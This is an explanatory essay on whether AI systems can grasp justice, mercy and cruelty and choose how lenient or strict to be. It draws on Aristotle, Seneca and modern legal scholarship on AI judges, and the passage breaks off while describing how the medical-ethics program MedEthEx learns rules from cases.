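# Can AI understand justice, mercy and cruelty, and judge when to be lenient or strict?

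## What justice, mercy and cruelty are, and what grasping them would take

Machine ethics is a field shared by philosophy and computer science that studies whether machines can make moral judgments and how people should build the ones that do. Two of its related questions are whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can grasp the difference between justice and injustice, and between mercy and cruelty, and whether it can tell how lenient or strict to be in a particular case. Both began to matter in practice when people started asking large language models about moral and legal problems. These models ("models" for short) are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer requests. Philosophers have argued about justice and mercy since antiquity without agreeing on what the words mean, and much of the disagreement about machines arises because writers use the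 words in different senses.

Justice and mercy can conflict even in a simple case. John, a young man who lost his job during the pandemic and is struggling to feed his family, steals food from a grocery store. The judge can imprison him for theft, or can show leniency and order community service and counseling. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tests 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas, including this one. Its design draws on Rushworth Kidder, a writer on ethics who distinguished choices between right and wrong from choices between two rights, and who counted justice against mercy as the second kind.

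Each option has drawbacks. Prison upholds the law and may deter others, but John's absence hurts his family, and he may find it harder to get work afterwards. Community service lets him keep supporting his family and deal with what led him to steal, though the public may think the court too lenient. The case omits facts that a real judge would want to know: the value of the food, John's record, whether he had asked anyone for help, whether he is sorry, and what penalty the statute sets.

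### Justice and equity

The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century work of Roman law, defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, this is the most plausible candidate for a core definition. A thief is due a penalty, among other things. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of desert, several philosophers have held that justice is done when people get the goods and evils they deserve, and philosophers of law have used the same idea to justify punishment. On this view, John deserves some penalty because he took what belonged to someone else. The grocer also has a claim under what philosophers call corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to put the victim back where he was. Even if the grocer is richer than anyone deserves to be, John still owes him the price of the food.

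The words "constant and perpetual" add a requirement of consistency. A just judge treats two cases alike if they are alike in the relevant respects, so if John gets community service, the next person who steals food for a hungry family gets it too. Justice means giving people what they deserve or are owed and treating like cases alike. This definition leaves open whether "due" refers to what John can expect under existing law or to what he would have under fair arrangements. On the wider reading, his family's hunger might itself be an injustice that somebody should have prevented.

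Whether two cases are alike also depends on which respects are relevant. If need is relevant, John's case is not like that of a man who steals steaks to resell them. Yuan and colleagues settle the matter by defining justice as even-handed enforcement that avoids the influence of "circumstantial details", and mercy as dealing with individual needs case by case. Under these definitions, any attention to why John stole counts as mercy.

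In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10), Aristotle asks why people praise both justice and *epieikeia*, translated as equity, when the two seem to differ. He answers that equity is a kind of justice, and a better kind than strict legality. Legislators have to write in general terms, but some cases fit no general statement. A judge who follows the letter of the statute in such a case reaches an unjust result, which equity corrects.

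Suppose the statute sets a minimum jail term for theft because its drafters had professional thieves in mind. If a judge has discretion (the authority to depart from a rule, or to choose within it, in a particular case) and goes below the minimum for John, she is being equitable. She is giving him what he deserves, which the statute had misstated, rather than a gift. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, stresses that equity can make a sentence more lenient or stricter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had tied equity to leniency, but Ransome finds no such tie in Aristotle, only a judgment that is just whichever way the general rule has erred. If John had robbed a neighbor hungrier than himself, under a statute that set penalties by the price of the stolen goods, an equitable judge might well be stricter than the statute prescribes.

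The case of Sharanda Jones shows how easily people confuse equity with mercy. In 1999 Jones, a Texas woman, received life without parole for conspiracy to distribute cocaine, although it was her first offense and involved no violence. President Obama cut the sentence to 16 years in 2015, on the ground that such punishments did not fit the crime. The legal scholar Perry points out in *Mercy* that this was equity in Aristotle's sense, although American law classes it as clemency and Jones's lawyer said she deserved the mercy she got.

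### Mercy

On the traditional view, mercy comes in after the judge has used equity to decide what the wrongdoer deserves. Suppose she has considered the lost job and the family, and has concluded that John deserves a month in jail. If she then imposes less for his sake, she is merciful. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, describes mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less severely than they deserve. Ransome lists the usual conditions: the wrongdoer is in the other person's power and has no moral claim to leniency, and the other person has no obligation to show it. Critics reply that a judge who gives John less than he deserves is unjust, and some of them argue on this ground that mercy should be kept out of the courts.

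According to Perry, philosophers agree that anyone who shows mercy must have a choice between a harsher act and a more lenient one, must take the lenient one, and must be in some sense unconstrained in choosing. They disagree about what "unconstrained" means. Jeffrie Murphy holds that the merciful person has a right to treat the other harshly and waives it, a view Perry thinks most philosophers share in some form. This fits the grocer, who may demand his money but doesn't have to, and can let John off without wronging anyone. But the judge has a duty to impose the just sentence and no right to waive it, so Murphy's view doesn't fit her case.

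Perry rejects Murphy's condition, arguing that a pirate can show mercy by sparing his captive even though he has no right to make him walk the plank. Perry's test is whether the pirate has power over the captive that no outsider can effectively force him to use one way or the other. Oddly, this means that a sentencing judge is never merciful, however light the sentence, because appeal courts can overturn a sentence that rests on the wrong factors. By contrast, an American president granting a pardon comes close to meeting the test. Murphy and Perry therefore both deny, for unrelated reasons, that John's judge can show him mercy. Tasioulas, who defends a place for mercy in sentencing, thinks she can.

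Tasioulas also holds that leniency is mercy only if the judge's reasons for it concern the wrongdoer's own plight. A state that releases prisoners to relieve overcrowding may be right to do so, but it is not being merciful to them. He adds, against an earlier argument by Alwynne Smart, that leniency given only to spare an offender's family is not mercy either. This matters in John's case, because the main benefit the dataset lists for community service is that he can go on supporting his family. A judge who chooses it only for the children's sake may be right to be lenient, but on Tasioulas's account she is not being merciful to John.

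Perry argues that mercy requires only an intention to benefit the recipient, not compassion. His example is Edward III of England, who ordered the execution of six leading citizens of Calais after a long siege but relented when Queen Philippa begged him to. Chroniclers remember this as mercy, although the king cared about his wife and not about the six men. By contrast, a duelist who runs off because he has left the iron on at home spares his opponent but shows him no mercy, because he doesn't intend to benefit him. The Calais case seems less decisive than Perry takes it to be, since a defender of Tasioulas could call it leniency granted as a favor to the queen rather than mercy. But the disagreement matters for machines, because intending to benefit someone is a weaker requirement than feeling compassion for him.

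Most writers start from the idea that mercy means treating someone in one's power less harshly than justice would allow, out of concern for that person. Compassion is broader. It is concern at another's suffering and a readiness to relieve it, so a person can also feel it for people who face no punishment, such as flood victims.

### Seneca on strictness and pity

The Stoic philosopher Seneca wrote *On Clemency* in 55 or 56 AD for his pupil, the young emperor Nero. Barrozo (2007), in *Punishing Cruelly*, considers it the first comprehensive treatment of cruelty and mercy in punishment. Seneca offers several definitions of mercy in case any one proves too narrow. In the translation reproduced in Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023), mercy is restraint in someone who has the power to take vengeance, or a superior's leniency towards an inferior in fixing punishment, or an inclination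 of the mind towards leniency in exacting it.

Seneca continues that the opposite of mercy is cruelty, not strictness as the ill-informed think, because strictness is also a virtue and no virtue is the opposite of another. Barrozo arranges these on a scale from pity through mercy and strictness to cruelty. The middle two are virtues, and the vice at each end is a corruption of the virtue next to it. If severity means how harsh a judgment or penalty is, strictness is high severity and leniency is low severity, and Seneca claims that a good judge has room for both. She can tell John in open court that he did wrong and make him repay the grocer, but spare him the jail term she could have imposed.

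Seneca treats pity as a defect, a sorrow brought on by the sight of distress, and modern readers tend to balk at this. "Pity regards the plight, not the cause of it," he writes, whereas mercy is "combined with reason". Part of his objection is that sorrow makes people worse at discerning facts and weighing justice. A judge who is moved by tears will let John off, and will let a weeping swindler off the next day for the same reason. Seneca's wise man gives alms, shelters the exile and frees the captive, all with an untroubled mind. He is merciful without being upset, so anyone who thinks that a machine's lack of distress disqualifies it has to answer Seneca's example. But the wise man still wants the good of the people he helps, so his calm is not a lack of concern.

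Seneca is less consistent on whether mercy departs from justice. He first says that everyone understands mercy to stop short of what one might deservedly impose. A few pages later he denies that a wise man would ever pardon, because pardoning means remitting a punishment that is due, and he claims that mercy acts "as if the justest thing were that which it has resolved upon". A merciful judge would give John less than he deserves according to the earlier passage, but according to the later one she would give him the sentence that is fair and good, and he would deserve nothing harsher. Mercy in this second sense is hard to distinguish from Aristotle's equity.

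Seneca is more helpful on how much to punish. When the injury is to others, he gives punishment three aims: to reform the offender, to improve everyone else by example, and to remove dangerous people so that others can live safely. He thinks lighter penalties usually serve these aims better, because people live more carefully when they have something left to lose, and a conviction carries less stigma when more people are condemned. These aims favour the lighter sentence for John, at least on the few facts given. He has a family and presumably some standing to protect, there is no sign that anyone needs protection from him, and a job would do most to stop him from stealing again.

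### Cruelty

Seneca defines cruelty more narrowly than people usually do. He calls people cruel when they have a reason to punish but do it without moderation. His example is the tyrant Phalaris, who used inhuman methods on victims who were not innocent. Seneca considers the objection that some people are cruel without punishing anybody, such as pirates who whip their captives and burn them alive. He answers that pleasure in torture is better called savagery, or even madness.

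Barrozo reads this as a standard for conduct, under which a punishment is cruel if it is harsher than its legitimate ends require. If two weeks of community service would achieve everything John's sentence should achieve, then a year in prison is cruel, even if the judge is calm, courteous and well within the statute. This reading is open to some doubt because Seneca's phrase is "harshness of mind", which Barrozo has to take to mean only that the punisher acts voluntarily.

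Barrozo finds four conceptions of cruelty at work in modern law, one of which is excess in punishing. Another, which he traces to Thomas Aquinas, concerns the agent's state of mind and locates cruelty in delight at causing suffering. A judge who enjoys John's humiliation is cruel by that standard even if her sentence is exactly right. A third focuses on the victims and covers the unjustifiable suffering of people whom others neglect, abuse or discriminate against. By this standard, a jailer who leaves John ill without a doctor is cruel even if he takes no pleasure in the illness and never thinks about John at all. The fourth is structural and doesn't require a cruel individual, so it might apply to a system that leaves a family without food as soon as the wages stop.

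In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar made unequal strength central to cruelty, which she defined as willfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. The forgetful jailer would not be cruel by this definition, because he has no such purpose. The ordinary meaning of the word is broader. It includes causing or allowing suffering with pleasure or indifference, and punishing beyond any good reason.

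An observer who knows the facts and the purposes of punishment can recognize excess by comparing the sentence with them, without considering anyone's feelings. To recognize pleasure or indifference, the observer has to know something about the punisher's mind.

### What a machine would have to be able to do

People often mistake evidence of one of three abilities for evidence of another. A machine might label cases correctly, calling the year in prison cruel and the deserved month strict. It might weigh the considerations on each side and choose the right severity. Or it might act for the right reasons, such as being lenient to John because of his need.

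Models have been able to do much of the sorting for some time. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet write all the scenarios, including John's, each with an action to match either value and an explanation of the conflict. They kept a scenario if it followed the format and its explanation mentioned both values. The explanation for John links justice with upholding the law and mercy with extenuating circumstances. This is fair but loose, since Aristotle would assign some of those circumstances to equity, and hence to justice. Weighing is harder to observe. The judge in the scenario has only two sentences to choose from, so a model's choice of community service shows which value it favored, but not whether it would have ordered forty hours or four hundred.

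The way a model is trained makes the reasons for its answers even harder to identify. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then tune it with human judgments, by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding the answers people prefer. Developers don't have to write a rule for cases such as a hungry person who steals at either stage.

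In a 2006 article on machine ethics, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences, such as a faulty calculator of jail terms. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built limits into it, as with software that cannot issue a sentence above the legal maximum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons from them to a decision. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, does this too and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. A model that writes two paragraphs about John's need and the grocer's loss looks like an explicit agent, but it is one only if those paragraphs influence its answer.

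This is the difference between moral performance, which is producing acceptable moral answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them right. Yuan and colleagues observe that models do impressively on several collections of human moral judgments, but that such tests don't adequately capture competence. A model might choose community service for John because hungry thieves tend to be treated leniently in the stories it was trained on. One way to find out is to change the facts. The answer should change if John had a full bank account, but not if his name were James. Passing this test is good evidence of competence but not proof, since a model could have learned a more elaborate pattern that covers those variations too.

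Competence in this sense may also fall short of what mercy involves. A model could base its answer on John's hunger, as a doctor bases a diagnosis on a fever, without having any concern for John. If Tasioulas is right about motive, the answer would then be lenient, correct and well grounded, but not merciful. If Perry is right, much depends on whether a model can intend to benefit someone.

John's case hardly tests a further ability, moral sensitivity, which is the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation. The scenarios in the dataset average 57 words, and the writer of John's has already selected the relevant facts, leaving little to read besides the lost job and the hungry family. In a real court file, the job loss might be one line in a bank statement, among hundreds of pages about something else.

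## The view that a machine cannot be merciful

Some legal scholars and philosophers think that no machine could show a defendant mercy, however well it read the case file and however light a sentence it chose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) take the firmest position in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that mercy is central to a humane legal system and "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They think there would be a reason for people to keep making some judgments even if machines came to produce better results in every respect.

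### Judges who could be judged

Their argument depends on role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could in turn face judgment and punishment. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process and to its effects.
2. This shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, because the judge knows that she could have been the one in the dock.
3. A machine cannot stand where the judged person stands. Nobody can take a year of its life or keep it from its children.
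4. So a machine cannot be merciful, and courts that hand judgment over to machines lose mercy.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, had already defended the first step as a principle of democracy. In the central passage, which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes in his Jotwell review, they argue that citizens in a democracy are jointly responsible for judgment. A juror who convicts John should be able to say that the law binds her too, and that he just happens to be the one answering to it this time. John should be able to say that the procedure is also his, and that someone else happens to be carrying it out. They treat the criminal jury as the clearest case, though they don't claim that this is why juries began. They value a jury even when a judge would have reached the same verdict, because jurors respond as human beings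 rather than officials and so recognize how hard judgment is on people.

Pasquale adds to the third step the claim that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows a loss of benefits. A programmer could make a robot look remorseful on its way to jail, but in his view the robot would only be simulating remorse.

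The argument is weakest at its second step. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez write that role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy, which leaves open that mercy is possible without it. To conclude that machines cannot be merciful even in principle, they need the stronger premise that nobody who lacks this vulnerability can show mercy at all. Their 2019 article also fits awkwardly with "even in principle", since it ends with the half-joking suggestion that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. One way to reconcile the two is to say, with Pasquale, that putting a machine on trial would change nothing unless it could suffer from the verdict. But then the machine is disqualified by its lack of sentience (the capacity to feel, including to suffer), and its legal position hardly matters.

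Seneca is a problem for the argument too, although Henderson and Brennan-Marquez place him in the tradition behind it. He addressed *On Clemency* to Nero, whom no court could judge. If only those who are open to judgment can be merciful, Seneca was asking Nero for something he couldn't give. A defender might reply that Nero was vulnerable in other ways. Enemies could overthrow him, and in 68 AD he killed himself after the Senate declared him a public enemy. This reply allows Nero to be merciful, but it changes the condition for mercy from being subject to the law one enforces to being exposed to ordinary human misfortune.

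Ordinary judges raise a similar difficulty. A seventy-year-old judge who sentences a boy of fifteen will never be a juvenile defendant. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation cannot be deported from her own country if she is a citizen. John's judge has a salary and a pension and is very unlikely ever to steal food. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that role-reversibility requires only that each person could have been in the other's role, however unlikely they are to change places now. The judge in the deportation case might have been born on the other side of the border. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the condition depend more on imagination than on risk. Defenders of the view then have to explain why a model trained on many accounts of hunger, arrest and prison can't imagine being in the defendant's place.

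It's also unclear whether hardship makes people more lenient. Someone who was once as poor as John and never stole may be harder on him than someone who has always been comfortable.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies more directly in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He calls role-reversibility a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and argues that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Suppose one end is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. A human judge who was exempt from the law might be careless with other people's liberty, so it makes sense to require her to live under it. A machine with no comforts to protect might not need that requirement.

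Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have an answer for democracy, because they hold that role-reversibility has value in itself, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. This answer doesn't help them much with mercy, because there they value role-reversibility for what it facilitates. If a machine could reach the same leniency without role-reversibility, they would have to show that the leniency was not mercy.

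### Whether mercy escapes rules

Brennan-Marquez gave a different argument in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's summary, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Machines may therefore help courts reach more consistent or more just outcomes, but mercy will be "far harder to automate". This conclusion is weaker than the one he and Henderson drew in 2023, since something can be very hard to automate without being impossible.

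How strong the argument is depends on the kind of machine. Following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, separates code-driven systems, whose rules experts write in advance, from data-driven systems, which learn from examples such as past rulings. A decision tree is code-driven. Federal sentencing in the United States came close to one after the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which produced a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it. (The Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005.)

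The argument is strong against code-driven systems. Suppose the programmers add a rule that halves the sentence of anyone who stole food while out of work. John then has a claim to the reduction and can complain if the program withholds it. Because the court now owes him this leniency, it is justice, or perhaps equity worked out in advance, rather than mercy. The same would be true of any other exception the programmers added.

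The argument from rules, as it stands, doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody wrote it a rule about hungry thieves. It can respond to details that no drafter foresaw, such as a note John left in the store promising to pay. In a sense a trained model still follows a rule, an immensely long one made of numbers, but a predictable decision can still be merciful. A judge of settled character is predictable too. Her clerk may know before the hearing that she will spare John, and nobody thinks her less merciful for that. Making her decision unpredictable, for instance by tossing a coin, wouldn't make it more merciful.

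Van Grunsven objects that data-driven systems project past rulings into the future. The values of human courts change as judges mature and as younger judges replace those who retire. If past judges had often spared widows and hardly ever spared drifters, a model that learned mercy from their cases would do the same. Developers can retrain a model, but she draws on work by Re and Solow-Niederman to ask whether governments and programmers could agree on the new values. This is a serious worry about whose mercy a machine would copy, but it doesn't show that the machine can't be merciful, since a young judge also learns partly by copying her elders, including their prejudices.

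Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* makes an argument that fits learned models better. He had defended AI judges against the complaint about role-reversibility, but here he criticizes them. He argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and these correlations are not enough to base the decision on the kind of reasons a valid judgment needs. In effect, he accepts that a machine could show moral performance but denies that this would amount to moral competence.

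If he is right, though, a model can't base a strict sentence on John's guilt any more than it can base a lenient one on his need. The lecture's contrast between justice, where machines may help, and mercy, where they struggle, then largely disappears. His argument also rests on an assumption about how models work, which researchers can partly check by varying the facts of a case and its wording separately.

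Mercy can also take the form of a general rule. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War, without weighing each case individually. His proclamation covered those whose offense fell between certain dates in 1964 and 1973 and who met a few other conditions. A clerk or a short program could have worked out who qualified. Defenders of the view can say that any mercy was Carter's and that the program would only have administered it. That seems right, and it gives machines at least a modest part in delivering mercy that a person has decided on.

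Tasioulas might doubt that the pardon was mercy if Carter acted to heal a divided country and not out of concern for the evaders. But a president could grant the same pardon because he was moved by what years of exile had done to these men, and it would be just as general. So mercy is undeserved because nobody had a claim to it before the decision, and such a decision can cover one person or thousands.

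### What a court owes the person it judges

Other writers care more about the person who receives the decision than about how the machine reaches it. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that giving high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She is mainly concerned with relationships in which one person already has duties to another, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient.

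Her central idea is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires another person to bear the decision's moral weight. That person must endorse the decision as her own for this particular individual, knowing what it will mean for him. A judge who reads out a program's sentence without endorsing it does not meet this requirement.

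Susienka distinguishes this from the common worry that nobody will be accountable when a machine makes a mistake. Suppose a machine gives John a month in jail, and a month is exactly right. There is no error, but nobody has looked at John and taken responsibility for sending him there. She thinks giving every defendant the same machine would not solve the problem, because equal treatment is not the same as recognition by an equal. She also says that such a decision "ought not leave us cold". Seneca would object if she means that a judge must be upset, but his objection would not apply if she means that the judge must grasp how serious the decision is, which a calm judge can do.

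Part of her argument is that an AI system would judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, when she deserves a judgment about her own case, "not a report about people like me". This is a good objection to programs that score defendants on a few facts about their background. But she goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since a doctor who knows how similar patients have fared knows something useful about a new patient. The objection is also weaker against a language model that has read John's own account of why he stole.

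Susienka considers the objection that AI systems are becoming agents. She agrees that many pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. She argues that they lack self-consciousness and emotion, and do not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. Someone who thinks future systems might have these features will not find this argument decisive, but she has a second one that doesn't depend on machines lacking them. Even if a machine could take moral responsibility for sentencing John, it would not have the relationship to him that other people have, and people might still be wrong to hand their responsibility to it.

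Tamez and Symons argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that AI can reduce the dignity of the judge's office, which depends on how well judges do their work and on whether the public respects it. In their view, no technology can reduce intrinsic dignity, the worth that every person has simply by being human. Judges earn the public's respect largely by giving reasons. If they rely on systems whose workings they can't explain, or let their own critical thinking weaken, people will have less cause to accept their decisions.

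Tamez and Symons disagree with Susienka less than it seems. They accept that people can fail to honor someone's intrinsic dignity without destroying it, and they allow that leaving frail old people to the care of robots may fail to honor theirs. This is close to what Susienka says about defendants. The two papers differ more over what to do. Tamez and Symons would let AI assist judges as long as they give their own reasons for the outcome. Susienka doubts that people with the power to overrule a machine would often do so, given the pressure to go along with its results. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

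Neither argument is specifically about mercy. Susienka's applies equally to harsh and light sentences, and a person facing life in prison may feel the need for a human judge more than John does. But her argument adds a missing step to the case against merciful machines. If mercy is undeserved, John can't claim that a court wrongs him by withholding it, though he may still have a claim to stand before someone who can grant it. That would explain how people could have a grievance against a court run by machines even if no one had a right to leniency.

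### Seeing the particular person

Van Grunsven builds on the work of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that a large part of morality lies in how people see one another. People usually recognize without effort that others have inner lives, as when a parent feels a child shiver and wraps her up. They also fail badly at it, and van Grunsven's main example is the long history of treating the gestures of autistic people as meaningless. Because people can do this well or badly, they can improve, which van Grunsven calls moral perceptual progress. Murdoch regarded it as an endless task. People keep changing, and van Grunsven argues that anyone with a fixed picture of another person is already misperceiving them.

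Some philosophers of law apply this to judges. Iris van Domselaar, on whose work van Grunsven relies, argues that meeting a citizen in person can lead a judge to set the law's abstract categories aside for a moment and look him in the eye. A judge who has filed John under "theft, first offense" might notice, as he speaks, that he is ashamed of something that isn't in the charge or on any form, such as having hidden his job loss from his wife for two months. On this view, mercy begins with noticing such things, and a judge who never meets the people she sentences misses many chances to be merciful.

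Van Grunsven gives two reasons for thinking that machines can't do this. One is that they depend on countable data points, and much of what matters about a person can't be turned into a number. The other comes from enactivism, a theory of mind in which perception belongs to living things that must keep themselves alive. A hungry animal sees an apple as something to grab because it needs food. According to the theory, a system with no needs would not perceive anything as important.

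She acknowledges that approaches to law based on perception are a minority view, and that whether her account convinces depends partly on one's philosophy of mind. A reader who rejects enactivism is left with the first reason, which is weaker now that machines can read more than forms. A language model can take in a transcript of everything John said, including the part about his wife.

The transcript would omit his face and voice, which is a loss if the judge reads them well. But van Grunsven's own example shows how badly people can read them. A judge may take an autistic defendant's flat voice for a lack of remorse, a mistake that someone reading only the transcript would not make.

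Van Grunsven takes the problem of biased judges seriously. One of her examples is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. She reports that employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after the law took effect. The figure doesn't measure how often judges misjudged the people before them, since employers may have settled the claims they expected to lose. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that seeing people in court leads to fair judgment. She answers that people can learn to see better, and that companies selling automated justice will have a motive to dwell on the failings of human judges. Both the motive and the failings are real, but she doesn't say how quickly judges learn or how many people they sentence in the meantime.

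The Catholic Church has reached a similar conclusion about discernment on religious grounds. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the Christian belief that intelligence is an essential part of how God created people in his image. LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025) reports that the note lists among AI's limits an inability "to replicate moral discernment" and to form authentic relationships. If mercy requires discernment, a machine that lacks it can't be merciful. But the claim is about discernment in general, so it would also mean that a machine can't be just. Readers who don't share the Christian belief about creation will want another reason to accept the claim.

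### Leniency without mercy

Suppose a human judge would have jailed John for a month, but a machine orders community service instead. He sleeps at home, looks for work and sees his children. Perhaps nobody has been merciful to him, but he has been spared jail just as he would have been by a merciful judge. It would be odd to tell him that jail would have been the better outcome because a person would have chosen it.

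Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept that their view can have this consequence. They describe their reason for keeping human judges as deontic, meaning that it rests on duty and holds even where machines would bring about better results. That leaves the question of who is owed the duty. If it is owed to John, he can presumably release the court from it and ask for the machine, as a patient can decline a treatment to which she has a right. If it is owed to citizens generally, which is how the democratic argument reads, he can't release the court, and he goes to jail partly for the sake of other people's self-government. Susienka avoids some of this difficulty by claiming only a right to a human decision, which its holder could normally waive, and only in some high-stakes cases that the public should choose by open debate.

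It is also unclear how much anyone should want to depend on mercy. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can make a society freer and more equal when they remove the need for human discretion in government, because they reduce the power some people hold over others. Even a kind judge has that power over John, and she might be less kind to him on another day. Role-reversibility, the requirement that judge and judged be fellow citizens who could have changed places, is partly an attempt to meet this concern. How far it succeeds depends on whether people like John ever become judges and whether judges ever end up in his position.

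## The view that a machine can learn when to be lenient and when strict

Many researchers in machine ethics ask whether a machine can reach the decision that a wise and merciful person would reach, and set aside whether the machine itself can be merciful. The best case that it can reach that decision starts from the idea that choosing how severe to be means weighing considerations, such as how much John's theft cost the grocer, how badly he needed the food, and how likely he is to steal again. Judges learn to weigh these things largely from cases. They read what other judges decided, and appeal courts correct their mistakes. Few could write down a formula for what they have learned. If the skill comes from cases, a program that learns from cases might acquire it too, without anyone having to find the formula first.

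Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, require only that a machine do what is morally correct in the situation and be able to justify it by citing an acceptable principle, so it doesn't need feelings. They think developers could train a machine without emotions to take suffering into account. They add that emotions often lead people to act against their own principles, which is close to Seneca's complaint about pity. By this standard a machine could give John the right sentence and defend it well, even if Tasioulas would deny that it had shown John mercy.

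### Starting from theory or from examples

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify designs for moral machines by where the morality comes from. In a top-down design, the builders choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and program the machine to apply it. In a bottom-up design, the machine starts with no theory and learns acceptable behavior from examples or feedback. Wallach and Allen expected that a capable moral machine would need to combine the two. They looked to Aristotle for a model, because he thought people acquire good character through practice but can also reason about what it requires.

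Jeremy, a small program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), shows what can go wrong with a top-down design. It is named after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who held that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure after subtracting the displeasure. For each person affected, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

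Suppose jail would very likely be very unpleasant for John (−1.6) and would be somewhat likely to please the grocer a little (0.5), for a total of −1.1. Community service would very likely be somewhat unpleasant for John and would leave the grocer indifferent, for a total of −0.8, so Jeremy recommends it. If a neighbor is also somewhat likely to get a little pleasure from seeing John locked up, the total for jail rises to −0.6 and Jeremy recommends jail instead, because it counts the neighbor's enjoyment of John's suffering as a reason to punish him.

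Anderson and colleagues rejected Bentham's theory on similar grounds, because it can permit violating one person's rights whenever other people gain enough. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. His list includes keeping promises, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice, which he understood as treating people as they deserve. Ross offered no procedure beyond intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, so Anderson and colleagues set out to have a program learn one from examples. In their hybrid design, people supply the duties and the program works out how to balance them.

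### A program that learned when to press a patient

The result was MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers only on what to do when a competent adult patient has refused a treatment they recommended. The health worker can accept the decision as final or take the stricter course and try again to change the patient's mind. Nobody is being punished, but the choice resembles a judge's because respect for a person's wishes conflicts with concern for their welfare.

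Three duties apply. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm, which here includes not allowing harm that the treatment would prevent. Beneficence is the duty to improve the patient's life. Respect for autonomy is the duty to let him decide for himself, and it has full force only if his decision is fully autonomous. For that, he must understand his situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

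Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. The harm at stake can be severe, moderate or absent, the benefit also has three levels, and autonomy has two, so there are 18 possible cases.

In one of these cases, a patient with an infection that will probably kill him refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure it, because his long-held religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The program uses the differences between these scores, so trying again is ahead by 4 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and behind by 3 on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the health worker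 should accept the refusal, because it concerns the patient's own body and he has made it freely.

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. They took the verdicts from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The table gives the advantage of trying again over accepting in each case.

| Refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
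|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumors about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, by a patient whose doctor thinks he is depressed | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

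The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each case supplies two examples, a correct preference and its reverse. If accepting is better than trying again in the antibiotic case, then trying again is not better than accepting. The program starts with the overly general rule that every action is better than every other, then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers every correct preference and none of the reversed ones.

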